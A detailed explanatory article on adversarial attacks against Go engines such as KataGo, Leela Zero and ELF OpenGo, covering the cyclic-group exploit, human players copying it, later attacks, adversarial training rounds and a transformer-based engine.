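The attacker makes no moves in this test, so neither its predictions nor KataGo's tendency toward loops can explain the improvement. A search of 500,000 visits is also practical, taking little more than a minute on the forum user's graphics card. However, ten hand-picked positions can't establish a rate, and finding one saving move doesn't guarantee that KataGo would play the rest of the game correctly.

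KataGo's play did not always improve steadily with more search. In one position, it preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000. Chance may explain this, since the search is partly random. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructs a family of abstract two-player games in which this kind of search makes worse decisions when it looks further ahead.

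### Longer traps for deeper search

The attacker adapts to victims that search. To measure this, Wang and colleagues counted the moves to capture from KataGo's last chance to win. They used 25 games the earlier attacker had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 the final attacker had won against KataGo with ten million visits. They assumed the fastest possible capture but included any delaying moves KataGo actually played. One randomly chosen game had a very complicated triple ko, so they replaced it.

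| | Against 1,600 visits | Against 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves-to-capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Shortest traps | 3 moves, in six games | at least 5 moves in every game |

If the true averages were equal, a difference this large would occur in about one in 70 comparisons (p = 0.014). The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few games, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. The positions from the games against deeper search also seemed more complex, with more moves to consider.

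The attacker's search assumes that KataGo doesn't search at all, so the attacker can't use it to work out how far ahead KataGo reads. It can still learn from game results how to hide a capture from a deep search. Late in its curriculum, the attacker played victims that searched deeply. When one of them saw a short trap coming and escaped, the attacker usually lost, and its value head learned to rate the positions leading to that trap as poor. Positions leading to longer traps ended in wins more often and received higher ratings, so the attacker's search began to prefer them.

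Selection could produce the same difference without any learning. If KataGo detects the short traps when it searches with ten million visits, it wins those games, and only the long traps remain among its losses. Wang and colleagues say this effect can't be substantial because the attacker still wins about three-quarters of its games. But removing the six three-move traps, 24% of the first sample, would raise that sample's average from 6.36 to 7.42 moves, an increase equal to about half of the difference. This probably overstates the effect of selection, since KataGo also wins when the attacker fails to finish off a trapped group. The traps also grew longer late in training, which supports the learning explanation.

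In the six three-move traps, the network steers the search strongly away from the right move. After KataGo's mistake, the attacker needs only two moves to capture the group. Yet KataGo solved none of the six positions with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000 or 100,000, four with 250,000 and five with 500,000. It failed the sixth at a million visits and solved it at 2.5 million.

The length of cyclic traps does not seem to be the only reason search struggles with them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about later attacks, KataGo's developer describes a different blind spot in the network that is only two or three moves deep and does not involve a loop. The developer says search fixes this blind spot more easily than it fixes cyclic groups because the blind spot is so short. But some cyclic traps are equally short and still take hundreds of thousands of visits to solve.

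For the hardest test, Wang and colleagues chose five random games that the final attacker had won against KataGo with a million visits. They again found KataGo's last chance to win in each game, but this time let it search with a billion visits, which would take almost two days per move at the speed the forum user measured. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. This suggests that a thousand times more search may not rescue a game once the attacker has reached such a position. The test doesn't measure how often KataGo would lose whole games with a billion visits, because the positions come only from games it had lost, and over a whole game it would have earlier chances to escape.

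### When the attacker allows for search

The win rates at a million visits and more probably understate how vulnerable KataGo is, because the attacker uses such a crude model of its opponent. In five of its nine losses at a million visits, it threw away a winning position through a mistake that A-MCTS-R avoids by simulating KataGo's search as well. How much of that search it has to simulate depends on the position:

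| Simulated KataGo visits | Mistakes avoided, out of five |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

If the attacker had converted all five positions and kept its other wins, it would have won 46 of the 50 games, or 92% instead of 82%. Simulating 100 visits would have been enough for three of these positions. With 600 visits of its own, the attacker would then need about 60,000 extra visits per move, 6% of what KataGo uses. The most difficult position needed 100,000 simulated visits, or up to 60 million extra visits per move, far more than KataGo uses.

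Wang and colleagues recommend this method for future attacks on engines that search deeply, and suggest it might also improve training. To confirm the benefit, they planned to repeat their match against a victim using 8,192 visits, with more games and a victim using a million visits.

### Search as a defence

Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes an engine more robust but cannot make it fully robust by itself. The position tests are better evidence than the win rates that search helps. KataGo found the winning move in 8 of 10 positions after a search that a patient user could wait for. Searching for a minute per move would give real protection against the earlier attacker, which trained against at most 256 visits.

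But more search doesn't protect KataGo nearly as well against an attacker that has trained against deeper search. KataGo must also search deeply on every move of every game, because its user doesn't know when a trap is coming, while the attacker trains once and then plays with only 600 visits. Training against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits was enough for the attacker to win most games against it at ten million.

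KataGo's results on a famous Go problem suggest that training is a better remedy when the network misjudges a whole type of position. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, depends on a huge group of stones in atari that the opponent must avoid capturing at the wrong moment. In an edited podcast interview published by Go Magic, Wu said that an engine trained only for normal play is "basically hopeless" at this problem, because such a group is so rare in ordinary games that the network misjudges it badly. Wu trained KataGo on the problem alone, and within a week it was finding interesting moves that Wu hadn't seen in any human analysis.

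Search also seems to help more when the network evaluates positions more accurately. A KataGo network from December 2023 had trained on looped positions. FAR AI reports that a newly trained cyclic attacker won 65% of its games against this network at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536.

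## Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other engines

The cyclic attacker trained only against KataGo, so its wins could come from a quirk of KataGo or from a weakness that strong engines share. Wang and colleagues tested it against several KataGo networks and then, unchanged, against two engines from other developers. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, also learned the strategy and played it himself. The attacker rarely beat the other engines, but Pelrine won most of his games.

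### Between KataGo checkpoints

An attack that beats one KataGo network can fail against another. Wang and colleagues played versions of the cyclic attacker from throughout its training against checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest, all with the passing defence and without search. Versions that beat Latest also beat checkpoint 127, but they did poorly against checkpoint 39, by far the weakest of the three. Early versions that beat checkpoint 39 did poorly against both later networks.

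Wang and colleagues conclude that each checkpoint has its own weaknesses. The two later networks also share one, since the same attack beats both. Checkpoint 39 may share it too, because the attacker kept winning some games against it. Its many unnecessary defensive moves can save a group by accident, so a low win rate for the attacker doesn't prove that a network judges the danger correctly.

The pass attacker is a clearer case. For much of its training, it won more than 90% of its games against both checkpoint 127 and Latest. By the end, its win rate against checkpoint 127 had fallen to about 22%, although that network was still just as vulnerable. Victim-play rewards an attacker only for beating its current victim, so the attacker had adapted to Latest and lost most of its ability to beat the older network. The attackers that Wang and colleagues trained separately against these two networks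 also did better against their own victims at every amount of search tested.

All of these networks come from KataGo's own training history. Engines that other people trained from scratch are a harder test.

### The same program against two other engines

Leela Zero is an open-source engine that the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released in October 2017, following DeepMind's published design for AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers supplied the computing power until the project ended in February 2021. Its last network is the same size as Latest, with 40 blocks and 256 channels. Its only inputs are the stones on the board over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, whereas KataGo also has hand-made inputs for liberties and ladders. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. Both engines have convolutional networks and learned through self-play.

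Wang and colleagues ran ELF OpenGo with its final network and 80,000 rollouts (roughly, visits) per move, the amount a weaker version had used against top professionals. They ran Leela Zero with its final network, no time limit and up to 40,000 visits. To check the engines' strength, they played both against Latest with 128 visits, which they estimate is about where Latest becomes superhuman. Each engine won most of its games.

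The attacker was the final version, with its usual 600 visits:

| Engine | Games the attacker won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1–8% |

The intervals overlap so much that the results give no reason to think either engine is more vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues later found a similar rate, 2.5%, against a transformer-based engine they had built.

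*Transfer*, a page on the project's website, lists two of the wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. The board has 361 points and komi was 6.5, so the attacker must have owned every point at the end of both games. Wang and colleagues had switched off resignation, and Leela Zero played on for 625 and 778 moves. The attacker's six losses on the same page were by only 21.5 to 52.5 points, much less than its published losses to KataGo. The margins were probably smaller because Leela Zero learned only from who won its games, so its training didn't reward winning by more.

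The attacker played these games at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's policy head. If that head gives a 1% probability to the reply Leela Zero is about to play, only about six visits will explore that reply, even if the attacker spends all 600 on a single move of its own. The attacker can respond to the unexpected reply when it searches again on its next turn, but it may have chosen its previous move for a continuation that never happens. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that modelling the other engines correctly would have taken a lot of extra programming. Wang was not sure it would have helped.

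The attacker's specialization against KataGo may be a bigger obstacle. For most of a game, its opponent is far ahead and has many winning moves. Engines that misjudge loops in the same way can still choose differently among these moves, and one of the moves may happen to connect the loop to a safe group. An attacker could learn to guard against many such moves, but if KataGo never plays the ones that would spoil a certain trap, training doesn't reward the attacker for guarding against them. Another engine may then play one without having detected any danger.

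David Wu gives much the same explanation in the comments on the essay. Wu expects engines to differ somewhat in how vulnerable they are to the pattern, but thinks it matters more that the attacker was trained only against KataGo. Wu also thinks an attacker trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably beat that engine consistently, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

### The dispute over low win rates

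One commenter on the essay inferred from the results that the other engines were nearly immune. The commenter argued that the problem was "more one particular AI having issues" than a fact about Go, because the attacker did so badly against Leela Zero.

The objection has some support, since a win rate below 50% does not show that Leela Zero's exploitability is above zero. An ordinary strong player might also win a few games in a hundred.

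Tony Wang's reply is that the attacker is nothing like an ordinary strong player. In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent has an expected score of

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{1-s}{s} .$$

For a score of 3.5%, this gives

$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{0.965}{0.035} \approx 576 .$$

The world's top-ranked player was rated 3,828 at the time. Someone who scored 3.5% against that player would be rated about 3,250, which Wang says is in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so scoring 3.5% against it should take an even better player. But the attacker loses to Wang, a weak amateur.

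The gap of 576 points is uncertain because it is based on only five wins. The 95% interval for the win rate corresponds to gaps of about 420 to 770 points. This hardly affects the argument, because even a gap of 770 points would leave the player around 500th in the world.

The attacker's real strength makes the contrast much larger. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level (kyu ranks count down as players improve). It modelled those human opponents as KataGo too, so the same handicap applied. The old open-source program GNU Go ranks several levels higher, at 10 or 11 kyu. Wang and colleagues estimate that GNU Go is 2,068 Elo points below Lee Sedol, so it should beat him in about one game in 148,000. Estimates across such a large gap are unreliable, but this one would have to be off by a factor of thousands for a player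 of this strength to expect five wins in 142 games against an engine at least as good as Lee.

The way the attacker won also suggests that these engines share a flaw with KataGo. According to Tony Wang, it won these games by capturing a cyclic group, as it does against KataGo. Wu entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero, and found that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups in the same way as KataGo.

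The commenter withdrew the objection after reading Tony Wang's reply. This particular program is little threat to someone using Leela Zero, which wins about 94% of games against it. But the program's low win rates are poor evidence of how Leela Zero would fare against an opponent that adapts to it.

### Pelrine's games

Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking, and the LessWrong essay compares that level to an international master's in chess. Players at this level normally have no chance against a superhuman engine. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's game records and then played without help from a program.

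Pelrine follows the program's three steps. He builds an inside group for the engine to surround, encircles the resulting loop, and captures it. He has to make the capture certain before the engine starts to defend, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win.

In the four games that Wang and colleagues illustrate, each stage comes at a similar point:

| Opponent | Setting up the inside group | Loop surrounded | Engine resigns |
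|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot with no connection to the researchers, was the strongest bot then available to play on KGS. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it. In the other game, according to FAR AI, Pelrine captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

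Pelrine then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. The nine stones also made the attack harder to set up, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inside group from the start. At move 141, Pelrine's outer ring had so many defects that the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither and lost the group.

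In the KataGo game at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which FAR AI expects to be at least as strong as Latest. By move 95, Pelrine had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the loop. Forming the loop was therefore not a mistake in itself, and KataGo went wrong only later, by failing to protect it.

Leela Zero had a clearer chance to escape. At move 95 of its game, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround the loop. The ring was complete by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have saved its group by capturing some of the surrounding stones. It did not detect the danger and resigned at move 199. These games show that the attack can work against engines using 100,000 visits, but one published game against each engine is not enough to establish a win rate.

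FAR AI reports that Pelrine won six of nine games in a longer series against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. This is much higher than the program's 6.1%, but Leela Zero searched far less in these games, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Nine games are too few to show that Pelrine would win more than half in the long run, but a strong amateur would not ordinarily expect to win any.

Pelrine's approach probably transfers better because a person can adjust the plan when an engine plays an unexpected move. Human players also tend to close off every escape once they are winning, while the trained program often leaves one open that Leela Zero can find by chance.

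Weaker players have used the attack too. In the 2023 Life In 19x19 forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player recalls that someone ranked 5 kyu on the Online Go Server had reported success two months earlier. A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand after giving them nine stones.

These results come from early in the effort to fix KataGo. Wu had begun adding looped positions to its training in December 2022, but the same player on the forum assumed that the KGS bots had not yet received the update. JBXKata005 therefore probably had little or no training on loops when Pelrine played it.

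Discussion of the essay covered its original title, which said that Go had been "unsolved", and who deserved credit for the human wins. One commenter thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten the engines, since a program had found the strategy with a large amount of computation. The essay's author compared the human wins to those of a chess player who prepares with a computer and then wins over the board. Pelrine's wins show that the strategy does not depend on the exact move sequences the program had learned.

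### Sai, FineArt, Golaxy and Minigo

The evidence for other engines varies a great deal. Most of it dates from 2023:

| Engine | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Wins by the trained attacker, Pelrine and other people | Firm |
| ELF OpenGo | Wins by the trained attacker and by people | Firm |
| Sai | Wins by people | Good, but without a win rate |
| FineArt | Wins by people, and misjudged test positions | Good, but without a win rate |
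| Golaxy | Misjudged test positions | Suggestive |
| Minigo | Misjudged test positions | Suggestive |

Sai is an open-source engine closely related to Leela Zero, and Leela Zero's creator co-authored the paper that introduced Sai. Wang and colleagues report that people outside their team have used the cyclic attack successfully against Sai, FineArt, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but they don't say how many games this took or how much the engines searched. Because Sai is closely related to Leela Zero, its losses are weaker evidence of a general weakness than an unrelated engine's would be.

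FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent, is closed-source. The early evidence of its weakness was a Bilibili video in which FineArt, Golaxy and KataGo all misjudge positions with cyclic groups. Tony Wang warned in the essay's comments that this didn't prove anyone could bring about such a position in a real game against FineArt. The later human wins showed that people could. They also fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that someone could learn an attack on an open-source engine and then use it on a closed one without access to its network.

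It remains uncertain whether the attack can beat Golaxy, a closed-source engine from Beijing Shenke Technology. Tseng and colleagues list it among the engines on which the attack works, as does *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. But Wang and colleagues don't list it among the engines that people have beaten, so the claim seems to rest on the positions in the video. The evidence for Minigo is similar, because Wu tested individual positions and not whole games. An engine that misjudges a loop would probably lose to a skilled human attacker, but it might play in ways that make the loop difficult to set up.

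There appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of the attack on any of these engines. This matters little for Leela Zero, because the project has ended and the network that lost in 2023 is its final one. Wang and colleagues also used ELF OpenGo's final network. The developers of FineArt and Golaxy may have retrained their engines since 2023, so the old results cannot show whether the current versions still have the weakness.

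## KataGo networks trained to resist

David Wu began adding looped groups to KataGo's training in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues disclosed the cyclic attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions modelled on the attacker's strategy. Online players then found other looped arrangements, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them. The value head can learn from the actual results of these games.

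This was enough to stop the original attacker, which lost about 94% of its games to KataGo's May 2023 network even when that network played without search. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker against that network. The fine-tuned version won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, again by capturing a loop. The original attacker had won 97% against Latest at 4,096 visits, so the added positions had made KataGo harder to beat but had not taught it to judge looped groups in general.

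Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks from the same training run, from December 2023 and May 2024. These networks had 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training with looped positions as the May 2023 network, counting the training data generated since such positions were first added. The researchers also hardened a network of their own over nine rounds of attack and defence, but newly trained attackers beat all three networks.

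### The two-stone gift

In one attack on the December 2023 network, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This attack does not involve loops. The gift attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

A minimal version of the trick needs only three points in a row. The attacker's apparently dead black group encloses the left and middle points, and KataGo's white stones surround the right-hand point on its other sides.

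| Stage | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | white | empty |
| KataGo plays on the left | white | white | empty |
| The attacker plays on the right and captures both stones | empty | empty | black |
| KataGo would like to play in the middle and recapture | empty | white | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so positional superko, the ko rule used in these games, forbids the move. The attacker can then play in the middle on its next turn. This connects the capturing stone to the rest of the group and turns the left point into an eye. If the group already has another eye, it is now alive.

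Some rule sets instead use situational superko, which forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. Before the gift it was KataGo's turn, and after the recapture it would be the attacker's, so the recapture would be legal. KataGo would still gain nothing, because the board would be back where it started with the attacker to move, as if KataGo had passed. The correct play is to leave the left point alone or to move on the right, which connects the middle stone to White's other stones.

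*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one game in detail. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, and the attacker later makes some incursions into KataGo's territory that ought to fail. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, harmlessly, and does so repeatedly over the following moves. The danger begins at move 263, when the attacker makes an eye at the top of the board. KataGo again offers two stones there at move 344, the attacker captures them, and move 347 gives the attacker its second eye. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side, and the attacker wins by 10.5 points.

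KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. That input describes the current position, but the recapture becomes illegal only after the two stones are off the board. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reports that the raw network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule changes. The developer notes that the choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move, and that similar shapes occur in real games where a different order of moves makes them harmless. The developer's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those cases.

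The attacker was slow to find this weakness. Its training started from the early checkpoint of the cyclic attacker that could beat Latest only without search. At one stage it learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it could learn to stall when it was ahead on that count but would lose if the game were played out. They began scoring games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped after they made the penalty larger than the one for losing every point on the board.

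The finished attacker is highly specialised. It won no games against Latest, even when Latest used only 4 visits. However, the blind spot is older than the December 2023 network. After the researchers disclosed the attack, KataGo's developer found that earlier networks misjudged the same positions.

Pelrine reproduced the gift attack by hand against KataGo playing without search. The winning game had three places where KataGo might offer a gift, and it did so in two. Inducing the error was fairly easy, but Pelrine also had to keep the score close enough for the revived groups to decide the game and leave KataGo few threats elsewhere. If KataGo plays a threat and the opponent answers it, the board has changed, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

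### Back to loops

The December 2023 network was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the 2023 attacker further, replacing its victim with newer KataGo networks over several months. The result, which they call the continuous attacker, won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits.

The continuous attacker builds nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, with two cuts between the black and white stones there. The original attacker's inside groups varied much more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training left fewer ways to exploit it, so the attacker was limited to a narrow one.

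Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network with this approach at 512 visits. Copying the shapes was not enough, because KataGo kept noticing the danger before the capture. In the winning game, Pelrine played a move that both threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the loop and took away one of the loop's liberties. KataGo gave up the string. It could still have saved the loop by capturing part of the inside group, but it played elsewhere and lost the loop too. Pelrine thinks the threat made the danger to the loop less obvious by giving the move an ordinary purpose. The adversarial program doesn't seem to use this double threat, so it may exploit another weakness that Pelrine did not find.

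In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, which was trained on them, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2023 attacker against the May 2024 network. The result, called the big attacker, won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It captures a larger, more oblong loop than earlier attacks did. The researchers stopped training it because games against a victim with more search had come to require a lot of compute. Its win rate was still rising at that point, so 56% may understate what an attacker could achieve.

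In one published game at 65,536 visits, the big attacker outlines a wide area open to the centre in its first 23 moves and completes the inside group by move 63. It starts seriously surrounding KataGo's stones only at about move 129. Along the way it connects some of its own stones, which gives the outer ring more liberties and makes it harder for KataGo to escape by capturing part of the ring. KataGo closes the loop at move 198, which is also its fatal mistake in this game. The attacker captures the loop at move 233 and wins by 120.5 points.

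A person can copy this attack much more easily than the continuous one. Pelrine tried it on the December 2023 network so that the results would be comparable, and won on the third attempt with KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's move 142 seemed to respond to some danger, because it made an eye for its group although it could have gained points elsewhere and the group had many ways to run. It then let Pelrine wall the group in. Even at move 232 it could have forced a seki between the loop and one of the surrounding groups, which would have given it unlimited time to capture another part of the ring.

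### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer adds looped positions sparingly because the engine must stay as strong as possible in ordinary games. To test a more intensive defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim, which started as Latest, and an attacker, which started as the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the newest attacker and the rest against itself. Once its results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and fine-tuned the attacker against it.

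In each round, the victim with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training to resist. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents played badly by ordinary standards, and it remained vulnerable when it used very little search.

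Every attacker in the series captured a loop, but the loops and the groups inside them changed as the victim adapted:

- In the first round, the attacker put a small living group inside the loop and let the victim's loop have an eye.
- In the second, the inside group became very large.
- In rounds four to six, the attacker marked out territory of its own and let the victim invade, which cut off a small group and closed the loop around it.
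- In rounds seven and eight, the inside group contained ko fights.
- In the ninth, the attacker eventually dropped the kos and built a small diamond of stones, which the victim enclosed in a square.

These differences hardly matter to a human defender, because in all the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, the inside group has few liberties and capturing it in time saves the loop. The network, however, seemed to learn each version almost separately.

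Training ended with the ninth attacker, which won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Some earlier attackers had done much worse against their own victims, especially in rounds five, six and eight. The ninth attacker also beat all the victims from those rounds, so the earlier attackers had probably done badly because they got stuck refining a poor version of the attack, not because the victims were close to secure.

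The ninth attacker also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. The December 2023 network had trained on hand-written positions and the nine-round network on games against attackers, yet they shared part of the weakness. The continuous attacker, which had trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the nine-round network.

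The attackers in the series had all developed alongside the victim, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more against only the finished network. The atari attacker started from the same early checkpoint as the gift attacker and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. Like that checkpoint, it leaves many of its own stones in atari, but it also gets the victim to build a long loop held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one point, the owner can play on the other.

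The atari attacker turns that routine reply into a blunder. After surrounding the loop, it plays in the gap of one joint, and the victim connects on the other point. This uses up a liberty that the group needed, and the attacker captures the entire loop on the next move. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

The other new attacker, the stall attacker, was trained starting from the finished cyclic attacker and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. It usually passes on its first few turns, then captures a loop. When it passes as Black, KataGo could pass too and win at once through komi, but a KataGo setting prevents this. With that setting off, the attack no longer works when the attacker plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker would have learned another cyclic attack if they had trained it with the setting off.

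### Which attacks fade with search

The attacks differ most in how often they still win when KataGo searches more. All the attackers here use 600 visits, and the percentages are their win rates.

| Attacker | Victim | Captures a loop? | With less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in 2023 | May 2023 network | Yes | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Gift | December 2023 network | No | 91% at 512 | Drops sharply above 1,024 |
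| Continuous | December 2023 network | Yes | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Big | May 2024 network | Yes | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Ninth round | Nine-round network | Yes | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Atari | Nine-round network | Yes | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Stall | Nine-round network | Yes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The gift attack weakens because the attacker cannot lengthen its short trap. Pelrine also points out that the attack requires two conflicting things of KataGo's search. KataGo must consider the area important enough to play the gift there, but must not search it deeply enough to see the group come back to life. A cyclic attack, by contrast, works better the less KataGo searches around the loop.

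Attacks that use a loop don't always beat deep search, though, as the atari and stall attackers show. The amount of search in training doesn't explain the difference either. None of the last six attackers in the table trained against a victim with more than 1,024 visits, yet three of them won many games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that those three may have benefited from more training, or from starting with an attack that already worked against deep search. The stall attacker doesn't fit the second explanation, since it also started from such an attack.

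The gift, atari and stall attackers used slightly more visits than their victims in the 512-visit games, so they might have won by searching more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the attackers' visits while keeping the victims at 512. The attackers still won between 55% and 91% of their games with 64 visits and 13% to 29% without search, so they were exploiting real errors in the victims' play.

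The nine-round network's good results at 4,096 visits are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a long time before its win rate suddenly rose, so a stalled training run may still succeed later. The ninth-round attacker beats the same network at much higher visit counts, which is direct evidence that an attack can work.

### KataGo's networks since May 2024

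No one appears to have published a test of a trained attacker against any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. KataGo introduced a larger 28-block series that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because they would have had to adapt their modified code to a newer version of the engine. KataGo's site lists two more strong networks in March and April 2026, followed by the switch to transformers in August. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5, published in May 2026, describe bug fixes, faster training and experimental support for training transformers, but no work on resistance to attacks.

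In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because looped positions vary in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover. A looped group can have a large eye, a small one or none, it can race against groups inside or outside the loop, and any of these fights can involve kos or shared liberties. On *Beyond the Board*, Wu adds that an attacker tends to find one or two of KataGo's flaws in these positions more or less by chance and then concentrate on them. Adding the attacker's games to the training data can therefore leave many other flaws uncorrected.

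Switching to transformers might help, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was less vulnerable to looped positions. Tseng and colleagues note that the network still misjudged some of these positions, and a transformer engine they trained also lost to a cyclic attacker.

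Shin Jin-seo's handicap match in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points after 221 moves. His lead shrank by about seven points from the start of the game, as one would expect from ordinary handicap play.

In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go engines by "playing dumb", even when the engine has nine extra stones, according to the Chinese outlet 三言财经. Ke was describing the discovery that a very weak program could beat a strong one and that people could copy it, but the report does not include the engine version or a game record.

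Running the old attackers against KataGo's current network would not be a sufficient test. At 4,096 visits, the May 2024 network lost 3% of its games to the continuous attacker but 75% to an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

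## A Go engine built on a transformer

Until 2024, every engine known to lose to the cyclic attack used a convolutional network, though closed-source engines such as FineArt can only be said to have probably used one. Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the weakness by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer and training the new engine from scratch. They finished the engine in January 2024, and it also lost to cyclic attacks.

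### Why convolution was a suspect

A convolutional layer typically computes the new values at a point from that point and its eight neighbours, so information takes nine blocks of the usual design to cross the full-size board. Latest has 40 blocks as well as global pooling, so distance alone does not explain why it misjudges loops. But a network built from small neighbourhoods may tend to learn local rules. David Wu suggested that KataGo's network judges whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on larger groups.

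The engines also share a training method. In an online comment on the 2023 results, Tony Wang wrote that the team had been wondering whether the weakness came from convolutional networks or from AlphaZero-style training. Testing more of the existing engines could not settle this, because they all used both.

A vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, has no built-in preference for neighbouring points. The version that Tseng and colleagues used divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points and represents each patch by 384 numbers. The full-size board, padded to 20 by 20, has 100 patches. From each patch $i$, a transformer layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are all lists of numbers. It then combines the values of all the patches:

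$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}} ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when the query of patch $i$ matches the key of patch $j$, however far apart the two patches are. Stones on opposite sides of a loop can therefore affect each other within a single layer. If the cyclic weakness came from convolution's narrow view, an engine like this should not have it.

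### Training the engine

The new network has 16 layers and about 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million for Latest. It has the same inputs and output heads as KataGo's networks. Tseng and colleagues tried 21 combinations of patch size, width and depth on KataGo's training data to find a good design, but the final engine learned only from games between transformers.

The researchers started with a 4-layer transformer, which could play games quickly, and moved to 8 layers and then 16. Each larger network trained first on the smaller networks' games and then on games it played against itself. The 16-layer network was 286 Elo points stronger than the 8-layer network after training on the earlier games, and self-play added only another 18.

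KataGo begins about 14% of its self-play games from special positions that seldom arise otherwise. Tseng and colleagues did not have this collection, so the transformer had no prepared examples of loops. Latest also had none, because it dates from before KataGo's developers added looped positions.

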